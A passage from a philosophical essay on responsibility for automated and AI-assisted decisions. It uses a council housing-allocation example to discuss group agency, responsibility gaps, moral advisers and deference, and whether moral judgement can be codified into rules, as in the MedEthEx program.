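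Now suppose the panel stops meeting. Each member enters a yes or no for each condition, and a program counts the votes and sends an offer if both conditions pass. It sends one, and the family next in line loses the last suitable flat. When the family asks who decided, Ben and Cleo can truthfully say that they would have refused. Ada agreed with the result, but her votes alone could not have produced it. The program combined the votes as instructed.

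The members are still responsible for their votes on the conditions, and whoever adopted the premise-based rule is responsible for letting those votes settle the result. That choice has a good defence, since every applicant receives reasons under the rule and similar findings get the same treatment. A clerk applying the rule by hand would have reached the same result as the program.

The software does change what the members notice. If they had met in person, Ben and Cleo would have seen that the panel was about to grant a claim they opposed, and the three could have reconsidered the evidence about repairs. List and Pettit describe groups that work this way. Members take a provisional vote, check it against what the group has already accepted, and decide together what to revise if the two conflict. Such a group can respond to reasons as a body. A panel whose members never see the results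 can't do this unless the program alerts them to such conflicts. Automating the procedure can therefore weaken the case for treating the panel as an agent, even if every result stays the same.

The dilemma also doesn't show by itself that the panel can deserve blame. A sceptic can describe the panel as three people and a rule, and say that a surprising result doesn't create a fourth party. List and Pettit still need an account of what responsibility requires and a reason to think that a group can meet those requirements.

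### Are companies and AI systems alike?

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) applies the same account of responsibility to groups and machines. Both can be non-human agents that pursue goals and make a difference to society. On this account, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions.

1. It can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them.
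2. It has, or can get, the information it needs to make those judgements.
3. It has control over the choice.

None of these conditions mentions a body or feelings. List tentatively concludes that some companies meet them, that artificial systems might too, and that both could hold limited rights. He treats consciousness as a separate question. If artificial systems became conscious, there might be a case for giving them a stronger moral status, but he considers this very hypothetical.

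*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) uses the example of a company that dumps untreated waste in a river to save money to show how a group might meet such conditions. It draws on Peter French's idea that a corporation has an internal decision structure, with an organisation chart that sets out who does what and policies that set out how to decide. If the policies require committees to weigh environmental damage against the cost of proper disposal, the company can compare its options and know that one of them is harmful. Courtenage adds that individuals cannot be held responsible, singly or jointly, when policy binds them to decide in a certain way. This goes too far, because a director who finds that the policy requires poisoning a river can object, try to change it or resign.

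Courtenage does not think a machine can be responsible in the same way. People generally excuse someone whose choices result from manipulation she knows nothing about. Courtenage compares a machine to such a person because its designers have settled the beliefs and desires on which it acts. A company also has a design, but it can overcome that design's influence because it acts through human members who can choose freely. He allows a possible exception for a machine whose design is so general that it leaves most things open, since the design's influence might then be too weak to excuse the machine.

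Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that either groups or machines can be morally responsible. They argue that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency requires, those capacities would come from engineering and programming, which would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. A group likewise receives its aims and procedures from the people who set it up. In their view, human beings remain responsible for what groups and machines do.

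The dispute is about whether an agent's history matters to its responsibility. List's conditions concern what an agent can do now, while Hakli and Mäkelä also ask how it came to be that way. Their question is reasonable, because if a manipulator planted someone's values last night, that person seems less to blame for acting on them. But parents and teachers shape children without their consent, and if that were always an excuse, no adult would be responsible for anything.

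A plausible difference is that adults can examine what others taught them and reject some of it. By this test, a company whose members can rewrite its policies does fairly well. The housing program fails, and so would a panel whose members could only feed votes into a rule they could not change. A machine that could revise its own aims in response to criticism might pass, as Courtenage's exception suggests. But a council may have reason not to want such a machine, since it might revise the aims the council had given it.

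### People and tools together

F. Allan Hanson proposes a theory of extended agency. A person with a tool can do things she could not do alone, so Hanson treats the person and the tool together as the agent and assigns responsibility to that combination. On this view, the refusal came from the officer, the program and the housing register as a unit.

Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-mediated communication as co-production between humans and machines*, makes a similar proposal for texts that people write with the help of an algorithm. The example is a text by GPT-2, an early language model, which continued a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The text read much like a news report, except that the unicorns had four horns, a mistake any competent speaker of English would notice. Ferreira therefore argues that readers should judge such a text only once, as the work of a group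 that includes people able to correct it, which means that whoever publishes it cannot blame the machine for such mistakes.

Ferreira uses criteria from the philosopher Stephanie Collins to show that this is a real group agent. The group needs its own procedure for choosing goals and roles, based at least partly on moral considerations. Agents must fill those roles, have some influence on the decisions, know enough about the decisions to follow them, and have committed themselves to doing so. The last requirement is a problem for a program, which follows its instructions without committing itself to anything. Ferreira suggests counting the algorithm as one of the group's material resources instead of as a member.

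This solution is sensible, but it gives up the most distinctive part of Hanson's view. A hospital's scanner is one of its resources, but few people think the scanner shares responsibility for a missed tumour. A defender of extended agency might answer that joint responsibility is not divided into shares, so including the program does not reduce what the officer and the council owe. In that case, including it makes no practical difference to the applicant.

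Thinking about the whole unit still helps in deciding which people to question. Ferreira draws on Kirsten Martin, who argues that responsibility for an algorithm's output moves towards its users if they can see and correct its mistakes, and otherwise lies with the developer. The housing officer couldn't see which starting date the program used, so by this standard the supplier is mainly responsible until someone tells him the date.

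Philosophers still debate whether a mixed unit of people and AI can be more than a useful description. At a University of Oxford workshop in July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether such a group agent could be blameworthy.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn have already produced responsibility gaps. His argument can be set out in steps.

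1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour to a sufficient degree.
2. The makers and users of some learning machines cannot do this, because the machines change their behaviour in use.
3. The machines cannot bear responsibility themselves.
4. So when one of these machines does harm, there may be no one who is responsible for it.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so he expected the gap to remain.

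The second step depends on learning. Anyone who had read the housing program's code could have predicted that the applicant would get 65 points, and the programmer could have asked the council which date it meant. Explicit rules instead raise the older problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say who was responsible for what.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, and the interface was bad. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety, that she ignored them and failed to notice that the machine was set to give an overdose. The machine's reliability was exaggerated, and accident reports were not properly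 followed up. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others. Blame can be just as hard to assign in large public schemes that use very simple arithmetic, as happened with Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare debts.

The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap need different remedies. There were many faults behind the Therac-25 accidents, and better records and clearer duties would have made it easier to trace them to people. In a case like those Matthias describes, a perfect record might show that everyone had behaved well. Reading the code might not help either, because what a machine learns next depends on what it encounters in use.

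The learned housing model falls in between. Nobody chose its weights, but if the supplier fits it once and doesn't change it afterwards, the council can test it on thousands of old applications before sending any letters. A council that skipped this test could hardly say that the model's behaviour was unpredictable. Matthias's argument is stronger for a model that keeps changing after testing.

### Denying the gap or filling it

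One way to deny the gap is to reject Matthias's first step. A person may be responsible for a harm she did not specifically foresee if she knew, or should have known, what kind of risk she was taking. Batya Friedman discusses a programmer who released a worm, a self-copying program, on the Internet as an experiment. It spread much faster than he had expected. Friedman asks whether he was really negligent, since such programs were then fairly new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people would not accept his excuse today, because they are familiar with worms and viruses.

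Unpredictability therefore eventually stops being an excuse. A council that let a constantly changing model send refusals without limits or checks would be to blame for that choice, like the user of Nyholm's randomising device.

This reply narrows the gap but does not close it, because harm can still occur when everyone has taken reasonable care. Someone who denies the gap can say that nobody is to blame in such cases because nobody did wrong, as when a storm brings down a sound roof. The storm comparison is not quite fair to the person harmed, since the council chose the system and benefits from using it. But the council owes her an explanation and a remedy even when nobody is to blame, so the lack of a culprit is less troubling than Matthias's conclusion suggests.

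To fill the gap, List suggests that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if there is an arrangement for transferring liability, or both. The second condition is much easier to check, because a company or insurer agrees beforehand to pay for the harm and a regulator can read the contract. Like Nissenbaum's strict liability, this arrangement secures compensation without assigning blame. Checking the first condition would require a test for moral agency that philosophers could agree on, which they don't have.

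In a 2022 talk at TU Delft's *Collectives and AI systems*, Hein Duijf compared the responsibility gaps that technology is said to produce with those that arise in organisations and from the combined effects of many people's actions on the climate. If the comparison is sound, harms for which no individual is responsible are not unique to machines, and some of what people have learned about organisations should apply to machines too.

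Two 2025 works discussed earlier give reasons not to fill the responsibility gap by holding a machine responsible. Schmitz and Bryson warn about ethics sinks, and Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot answer for its output.

These objections have much less force against holding an organisation responsible. Suppose the programmer, the officer and the councillors each did a reasonable job, but one department received complaints and another maintained the code, so for years nobody connected the complaints to the code. Perhaps no individual deserves much blame. The council as a body had the information and could have changed how it handled complaints. It can also explain itself to the applicant, offer her a flat and reorganise its departments. Pettit argues that if people refuse to hold groups responsible in such cases, individuals will have an incentive to organise in ways that let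 them escape blame.

Holding groups responsible also carries a danger, because a council can apologise as a body to spare its councillors from having to. Group responsibility is a useful addition only if it leaves individual responsibility unchanged. A director who voted to dump the waste is still to blame after the company has paid its fine.

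## The view that machines should advise and people decide

A council that accepts responsibility for its housing decisions may still want help making them. On the advisory view, a machine may give the person in charge information or questions to consider, and that person then decides. The person keeps the power to decide, so most objections to delegation do not apply, though they may still defer to the machine.

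Suppose two applicants have 70 points each, the office has one large flat, and the council leaves ties to the officer. One applicant has waited four years and lives in a damp flat that is making her ill and has one bedroom too few. The other has waited ten years in a flat with two bedrooms too few. Philosophers have proposed two kinds of adviser, which would help the officer in very different ways.

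### An adviser that applies the user's values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that would give people moral advice. They start from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. A shopper who cares about hens, for example, may still choose eggs by the picture on the box because she has no time to find out how each farm keeps its birds.

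1. The user supplies the values. She can state them, answer questions about sample cases so that the program can work out her rules, or choose a version that experts have prepared, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.
2. The program gathers the facts that matter given those values.
3. It works out how well each option satisfies them, taking likely results into account.
4. It recommends the best option and ranks the others.
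5. The user accepts or rejects the advice.

Experts would also build in "moral filters", so that nobody could get advice to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the adviser would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right.

The model for the advisory software is the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined being who knows every non-moral fact, considers them all at once, has no stake in the matter, and judges consistently and without passion. Firth's observer doesn't judge from any particular person's point of view, whereas the software's advice depends on the user's principles and always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

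Suppose the officer tells the program that he wants to relieve the most hardship, and he expects to house the sick applicant. The program finds that her landlord will fix the damp next month, while flats this large come free about once in three years, so it recommends housing the family that has waited ten years. The officer has avoided a mistake by his own standards without changing his values.

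This works well for a shopper choosing eggs, because she is entitled to apply her own values to her own breakfast. But an officer deciding between two families is not entitled to apply personal values to their cases. Another officer, who cared more about the sick than about total hardship, might get the opposite advice about the same families. The council would therefore have to supply the values itself, as it did when it set the points.

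### An assistant that asks questions

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that such an adviser leaves the user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only accepts or rejects results, without needing to understand how they follow from her values. If the software broke down, she might judge no better than before she had it. They also doubt that she would ever revise her values, since people are already reluctant to do so and a reliable machine would make them more reluctant.

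Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to have the opposite effect. If the program tells a user with utilitarian settings to give half her income to charity, she may decide to give a third instead and adjust her principles to match. But this happens only when the advice strikes her as wrong, so she has no such prompt to examine advice she finds agreeable.

Lara and Deckers model their program on Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people bring forth their own ideas. The user has "the first and the final word", so the officer begins by proposing an answer, for example that the sick applicant should get the flat because her need is greater. The program checks his facts and mentions the landlord's repairs. It asks whether by "need" he means suffering now or suffering over the years. It reminds him that he favoured the applicant who had waited longer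 in a similar tie last month and asks what is different this time. It tells him what the main ethical theories imply and where he departs from common sense or the law. It may warn him that he has slept badly. It never tells him who should get the flat, but once he has decided, it advises him on how to carry out the decision.

| Task | Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser | Lara and Deckers's assistant |
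|---|---|---|
| Choosing values | The user chooses, within the filters | The user chooses, and may change them under questioning |
| Establishing facts | The program | The user makes claims and the program checks them |
| Weighing the options | The program | The user |
| Reaching a verdict | The program proposes and the user accepts or rejects | The user |
| Understanding the reasons | Optional for the user | The user has to give reasons and defend them |

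Lara and Deckers want the machine to withhold verdicts partly because they think computers lack the emotional sensitivity that moral judgement requires. They imagine that Geoff, who sees nothing wrong with eating mussels, finds some unknown animals that look like them. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to stop, whereas Lara and Deckers expect a computer to go on treating them as mussels. The example is dated, because a current language model that learned that the animals could talk would very probably advise against boiling them. Its advice would be no worse if, as Lara and Deckers could reply, it only imitates sensitivity. The better argument for withholding a verdict is that the user learns more by reaching one herself. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, treats the capacity to decide reflectively for oneself as the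 whole point of the technology.

The assistant would also struggle to be neutral. Lara and Deckers want it free of bias towards any ethical theory, but they also want it to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their judgements coherent. Philosophers who believe in several basic duties and no master criterion would regard this demand as taking sides. The assistant's choice of questions would also steer people. If it asks about the ten-year wait and never about the illness, the officer will think mostly about the wait. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition, which would at least expose the user to different questions.

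### What is lost by deferring

Suppose you wonder whether eating meat is wrong. You may surely trust a friend who tells you that animals can suffer. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks whether you may also trust the friend when she tells you, without giving reasons, that eating animals is wrong. Hills thinks you would then forgo moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong.

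Hills explains this grasp as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and identify the reasons from the conclusion, and she can do both in similar cases. An officer who houses the second family because the adviser recommended it may know that this was right, but he is no better prepared if the next tie is between a disabled applicant and one who faces eviction.

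Hills adds that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes earlier work in which she describes the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", unlike someone who merely has access to one. She does not object to people taking advice if they assess it critically, and she accepts that some people with poor judgement should simply do as a better judge tells them.

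In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and is sometimes obligatory. If the officer has good evidence that the adviser is more reliable and follows his own judgement anyway, the applicants bear the extra risk. Enoch agrees that deference feels suspect, and suggests this is because the person deferring may lack the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. People are normally upset by the particular thing that makes an act wrong, such as an animal's pain, but someone who has only taken another's word that the act is wrong may not be.

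Some of Hills's critics concede the loss but deny that it is a reason to ignore advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that disregarding reliable testimony would not bring more understanding. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. He thinks the problem with relying on it lies in the person's character, not in the act of deferring. He allows that the risk of doing wrong might almost always outweigh the value of judging for oneself.

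Howell also distinguishes three kinds of moral deference that are easily confused. People may defer about the facts relevant to a moral question, about what their own values imply, or about which values to hold, and he finds each kind more troubling than the last. Users of Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would mostly defer about facts and implications. A user who picks the Catholic version because she wants to learn what to value is closer to deferring about which values to hold.

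Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, looks for a position between Hills and Enoch. He thinks what sustains a moral belief matters more than how someone came to hold it. A student may accept a professor's moral conclusion in class without seeing the reasons for it. It would be disappointing if he still held it twenty years later only because the professor had said so, though nobody would mind if he held a belief about the range of arctic foxes that way. Knutzen limits initial deference to urgent cases and accepts that people sometimes have better uses for their time than moral reflection. On this view, the officer may follow the adviser on Friday if the flat has to go that day, but he should think the case through later, and an adviser that is available every Friday makes it easy never to do that.

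Hills worries that a person who defers loses moral understanding, while Enoch worries that other people will suffer if she judges badly. Enoch's argument is stronger in a public office, because applicants have not agreed to be harmed by an officer's mistakes while she learns to make moral judgements. But it applies only if the adviser is more reliable than the officer.

### Ten errors or thirty

Suppose the officer would decide 30 of every 100 ties wrongly and the adviser would get 10 wrong. If he always follows the adviser, he makes 20 fewer wrong decisions. Enoch's argument then strongly supports deferring, and so would Raz's test for authority.

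The officer might do even better by following the advice selectively. If every tie has one right and one wrong answer, and the officer's errors are independent of the adviser's, the 100 cases divide like this.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 63 | 27 |
| Adviser wrong | 7 | 3 |

The officer and the adviser disagree in 34 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of these, or 79%. Suppose the officer studies the disagreements and overrides the adviser in ten of them. If he is right in six of the ten, he removes six errors and adds four, so the total falls from 10 to 8. If he is right in only three, he removes three and adds seven, and the total rises to 14. Overriding therefore helps only if he is right more than half the time, in a set of cases where the adviser is usually right. Nothing prompts him to recheck the three cases in which both are wrong, because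 he and the adviser agree on them.

The average error rate may also hide where the adviser fails. Suppose 20 of the 100 ties involve unusual circumstances and all ten of the adviser's errors fall among them. An officer who is wrong 30% of the time in those cases too would make only six errors there. He should follow the adviser in the other 80 cases and decide these 20 himself, which would reduce the total from ten errors to six.

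On the same figures, a Socratic assistant, which only asks questions, would have to cut the officer's errors from 30 to 10 before the applicants were as well off as they would be if he deferred. It might do so eventually, but until then people would get the wrong flats so that he could learn. The count also treats all errors as equal, and leaving ten families in dangerous homes could be worse than making thirty wait another month.

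### Where would the rates come from?

Counting an adviser's moral errors requires knowing the right answers, and anyone who knows them seems not to need the adviser. Howell gives two replies. A person who judges well on some questions might test the adviser on those and then trust it on others. She might also take other people's word that it is reliable, as most people do with scientists whose work they can't check.

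Both replies help less with software than with people. An adviser that handles broken promises well may be poor at weighing illness against waiting, so success on one kind of question is weak evidence of success on another. People who vouch for a moral adviser also can't point to predictions that came true, as those who vouch for scientists often can. They can point only to further moral judgements, which others may dispute. Hills replies that nobody needs an expert on all of morality, only someone with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand. That seems true of a trusted colleague, but it gives us no way to arrive at a figure like 10%.

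Developers can measure agreement with human experts instead. The philosopher Meier describes an advisory program for clinical ethics whose recommendations, in preliminary tests, differed little from those of human ethicists. Such agreement is useful to a hospital that already trusts its ethicists, but a program that copied all their mistakes would score perfectly. People also disagree about which answers are correct. Lara and Deckers cite an MIT project that asked over two million people in more than two hundred countries what driverless cars should do in emergencies, and found that judgements differed significantly between cultures.

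A council could also count faults that it can recognise without knowing the right answer. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) uses kidney allocation as its test case and addresses mistakes caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. An auditor could check how often an officer or a program got the facts wrong, treated identical cases differently, or favoured applicants with certain surnames. These checks would miss errors by a decision-maker who was consistent and well informed but wrong about what matters.

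In Giubilini and Savulescu's design, an error could mean advice that does not fit the user's values. Someone could measure how often this happens, for example by visiting the farms behind a hundred boxes of eggs. But that error rate cannot support Enoch's conclusion, because an adviser that accurately applied a callous officer's values would make few such errors while helping him do a great deal of wrong.

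### Experiments with language models

In an early experiment, published in 2023, Krügel and colleagues gave participants advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The chatbot had argued for both answers on different occasions. Its advice swayed participants' judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. Much more capable models have since replaced the one tested, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

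Researchers have more recently studied which advisers people want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values seemed to favour and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option. Participants chose the third adviser in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%.

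This could mean that people like an adviser to challenge them on their own terms, which would be encouraging for Lara and Deckers. But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so some people may have chosen the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with it. The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies.

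Participants in those tasks could refuse all three advisers. They refused in 12% of choices when they would only consult the adviser and in 38% when it would act for them, with the same six situations used in both cases. People with more sharply ranked values were more likely to refuse to consult one. Many people therefore seem to distinguish between advice and action as the advisory view does.

Park and colleagues measured preferences, so their results do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind or whether participants would have noticed if it had. The results also do not show whether good reasons improve calibration, which means relying on advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Earlier research they cite gives reason to doubt that they do, since explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, right or wrong, and people who agree with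 the answer may examine its reasoning less. An officer who behaved this way would be especially likely to miss the three cases in which he and the adviser are both wrong.

### Does moral skill decay?

Even an adviser with a proven record might leave its users less able to judge without it. Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral skill, like other skills, comes from practice in real situations. If machines handle the situations in which people would have practised, experienced people may lose their skill and beginners may never acquire it. Lara and Deckers draw on her argument and suggest that people who leave moral decisions to machines would become less confident in making them. Hills's account also supports this concern, since she thinks people develop the abilities that make up understanding through practice.

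Vallor makes a philosophical argument and did not measure anyone's moral skill over time, but there is some evidence that other professional skills decay. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Before then, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

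It is uncertain how far such findings apply to moral judgement. Spotting a growth is a visual skill with a fairly clear standard of success, and few people practise it outside a clinic. An officer who leaves ties to an adviser still has to treat his colleagues and children fairly. He may remain generally decent but lose a narrower skill, such as noticing from an applicant's letter that her case is unusual. The adviser's design also matters, since an officer who has to propose and defend an answer before the program responds may get more practice than he would have had alone. Vallor herself thought that technology could strengthen moral skill as well as weaken it.

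A council could test this by asking officers each year to decide a random sample of ties without advice and write down their reasons. Reviewers who did not know which officers normally used an adviser could then assess those reasons, including how well the officers handled cases unlike any they had seen.

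## Can moral judgement be written as rules?

The council left ties to the officer because its points rule could not rank two applicants with 70 points each. The council could instead keep adding rules until the officer had nothing left to judge. Some philosophers think that no set of rules, however long, would give the right answer in every case.

### What a kind person notices

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. This takes more than a habit of sparing people's feelings, because sometimes an act will upset one person but the important fact is that another person has a right to it. A kind person has to notice that too, so she cannot be fully kind without also being fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues all belong to a single sensitivity to what situations require.

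He doubts that anyone could write this sensitivity down. However carefully a good person wrote her rules, she would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she had not changed her mind. She also could not rank her concerns in advance. If a friend is in trouble on the night of a party, she stays with him because his trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters. She might go to the party if he were only a little bored.

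McDowell argues that judgement without a formula need not be arbitrary. He uses Wittgenstein's example of someone who is told to "Add 2", writes the expected numbers up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008. Nothing the person wrote earlier ruled this out. McDowell infers that people who follow a formula also depend on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. This dependence is more obvious in moral judgement. When two people disagree about a hard case and have no arguments left, one may only be able to say "You simply aren't seeing it", but she may still be right.

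This reply shows that judgement without a formula can be rational, but not that there is no formula. On that point, McDowell mostly relies on his readers finding codification implausible. If he is right, some existing designs have a problem. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a software agent whose designers give it a fixed ranking of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property, before it meets any situation. The agent chooses whichever action is least unethical according to that ranking. It also relies on something outside itself to report which principles an action would break, and McDowell would say that identifying these breaches takes most of the moral judgement.

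### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends particularism, which at its boldest holds that there are no defensible moral principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle is the claim that every act of some type is wrong, whatever else is true of it. If two such principles ever conflict over an act, at least one is false, so a morality made only of them leaves no room for real conflict between reasons. A contributory principle is only the claim that some feature always counts for or against an act. The council's rule is contributory, because an eviction adds 30 points whatever the other facts are.

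Dancy rejects contributory principles because he thinks a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count on the other side. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Moral reasons seem to vary in the same way. It is usually considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but a torturer's sweat is no reason to wipe his brow. In the housing office, facing eviction usually counts in an applicant's favour, but perhaps not if she arranged the eviction with her landlord to get the points.

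The obvious response is to amend the rule to read "faces eviction and did not arrange it". Most people already allow exceptions to their principles. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example of the principle against hurting others, which needs an exception for self-defence. Dancy accepts that someone who keeps adding exceptions might eventually reach a version without any counterexamples that people can think of, but he objects that this longer version no longer states a reason. The eviction is a reason to house her only if she did not arrange it, but the fact that she did not arrange it is not itself a reason to house her.

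Whether a condition is a reason or only allows something else to be one matters to a philosopher who wants to know what reasons are. It matters much less to a programmer, because a program only needs conditions that pick out the right applicants. The programmer's problem is that she can't tell whether her list of exceptions is complete or she has merely run out of ideas.

Some defenders of principles make more modest claims. W. D. Ross thought that a few basic duties always count, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, while whether anything else counts depends on the circumstances. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge wrote a book defending "generalism as a regulative ideal", the view that people should keep trying to find principles. *Principled Ethics*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, praises the book for untangling the different strands of particularism. A council can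 keep looking for principles, as McKeever and Ridge advise, without believing that its present rule is complete.

### No vehicles in the park

Even when people agree on a rule, they can disagree about what it covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in a 1958 essay with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by cases in which competent speakers can reasonably disagree. Hart called this feature of rules open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

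Hart did not think better drafting would remove the problem. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Those who banned cars had decided that quiet mattered more than driving, but not whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When the toy car arrives, someone has to choose. The housing programmer made this kind of choice when she decided what "each full year" meant for people who had moved, but she made it once, for all of them, before any had applied.

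Lon Fuller replied to Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park by imagining that some patriots want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to exclude it. So a case may be hard even when every word in the rule clearly applies.

An office can accept all of this and still have moral reasons to follow rules. People can plan around a published rule, but not around an officer's sense of what matters. If the applicant had known that moving would restart her wait, she could have put off the move or asked the council first. Rules also make favouritism harder. Dancy concedes that special pleading, where people make exceptions for themselves, is a real worry, and an officer who judges every case on its merits can always find a reason to treat a relative's case as special.

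These are reasons to prefer a rule even to a somewhat better judge. Suppose the officer would decide 96 of 100 applications well and the rule only 93. The council might reasonably choose the rule, because applicants can check their own totals and need not worry that the officer favours friends. It would be much harder to defend a rule that got only 60 right. A rule also treats people equally only in the respects it mentions. The program took waiting time from everyone who had moved, and doing so consistently did not make it fairer.

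### A program that learned from four patients

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen tried to find out how much of moral judgement a computer could reproduce. Their first program, JEREMY, applied Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right act produces the most pleasure on balance. For each person affected, the user rates an action from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 and gives a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies them and adds up the results. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would save his life. Accepting his refusal might score −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, while trying to change his mind, with a small chance of success, might score 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. JEREMY would recommend trying again, whatever the patient's reasons for refusing.

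Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, reject this theory because it can permit violations of individual rights. They prefer Ross's approach, with several duties that can outweigh one another. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty wins, so they built a program, MedEthEx, to learn one. (*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends a single duty after all, to secure enough expected welfare.)

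MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score for preventing harm to the patient, for improving the patient's life, and for respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores for harm and benefit run from −2 to +2. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. The program learned from four cases, with scores given here in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

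| The patient refuses | Accept | Try again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
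| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

Fixed weights, like those in the council's points table, cannot reproduce these verdicts. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores 3 more on autonomy but 4 less on both harm and benefit, so it comes out higher overall only if 3*a* is greater than 4*n* + 4*b*. In the chemotherapy case, trying again must come out higher, so 2*n* + 2*b* must be greater than 2*a*, and doubling both sides makes 4*n* + 4*b* greater than 4*a*. Together, these require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

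The program therefore uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for conditions which fit every correct verdict and no incorrect one. It found that one option is better than the other if at least one of these holds:

- it is at least 3 ahead on autonomy;
- it is no more than 1 behind on harm, 3 behind on benefit and 1 behind on autonomy;
- it is at least 1 ahead on harm and no more than 2 behind on autonomy;
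- it is at least 3 ahead on benefit and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.

Under this principle, the doctor should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. The scores allow 18 different cases, and the principle settles all of them. The doctor should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the other nine, and try again in the remaining seven. Anderson and colleagues think the result supports John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their verdicts on particular cases and their general principles in light of each other. They add that the principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

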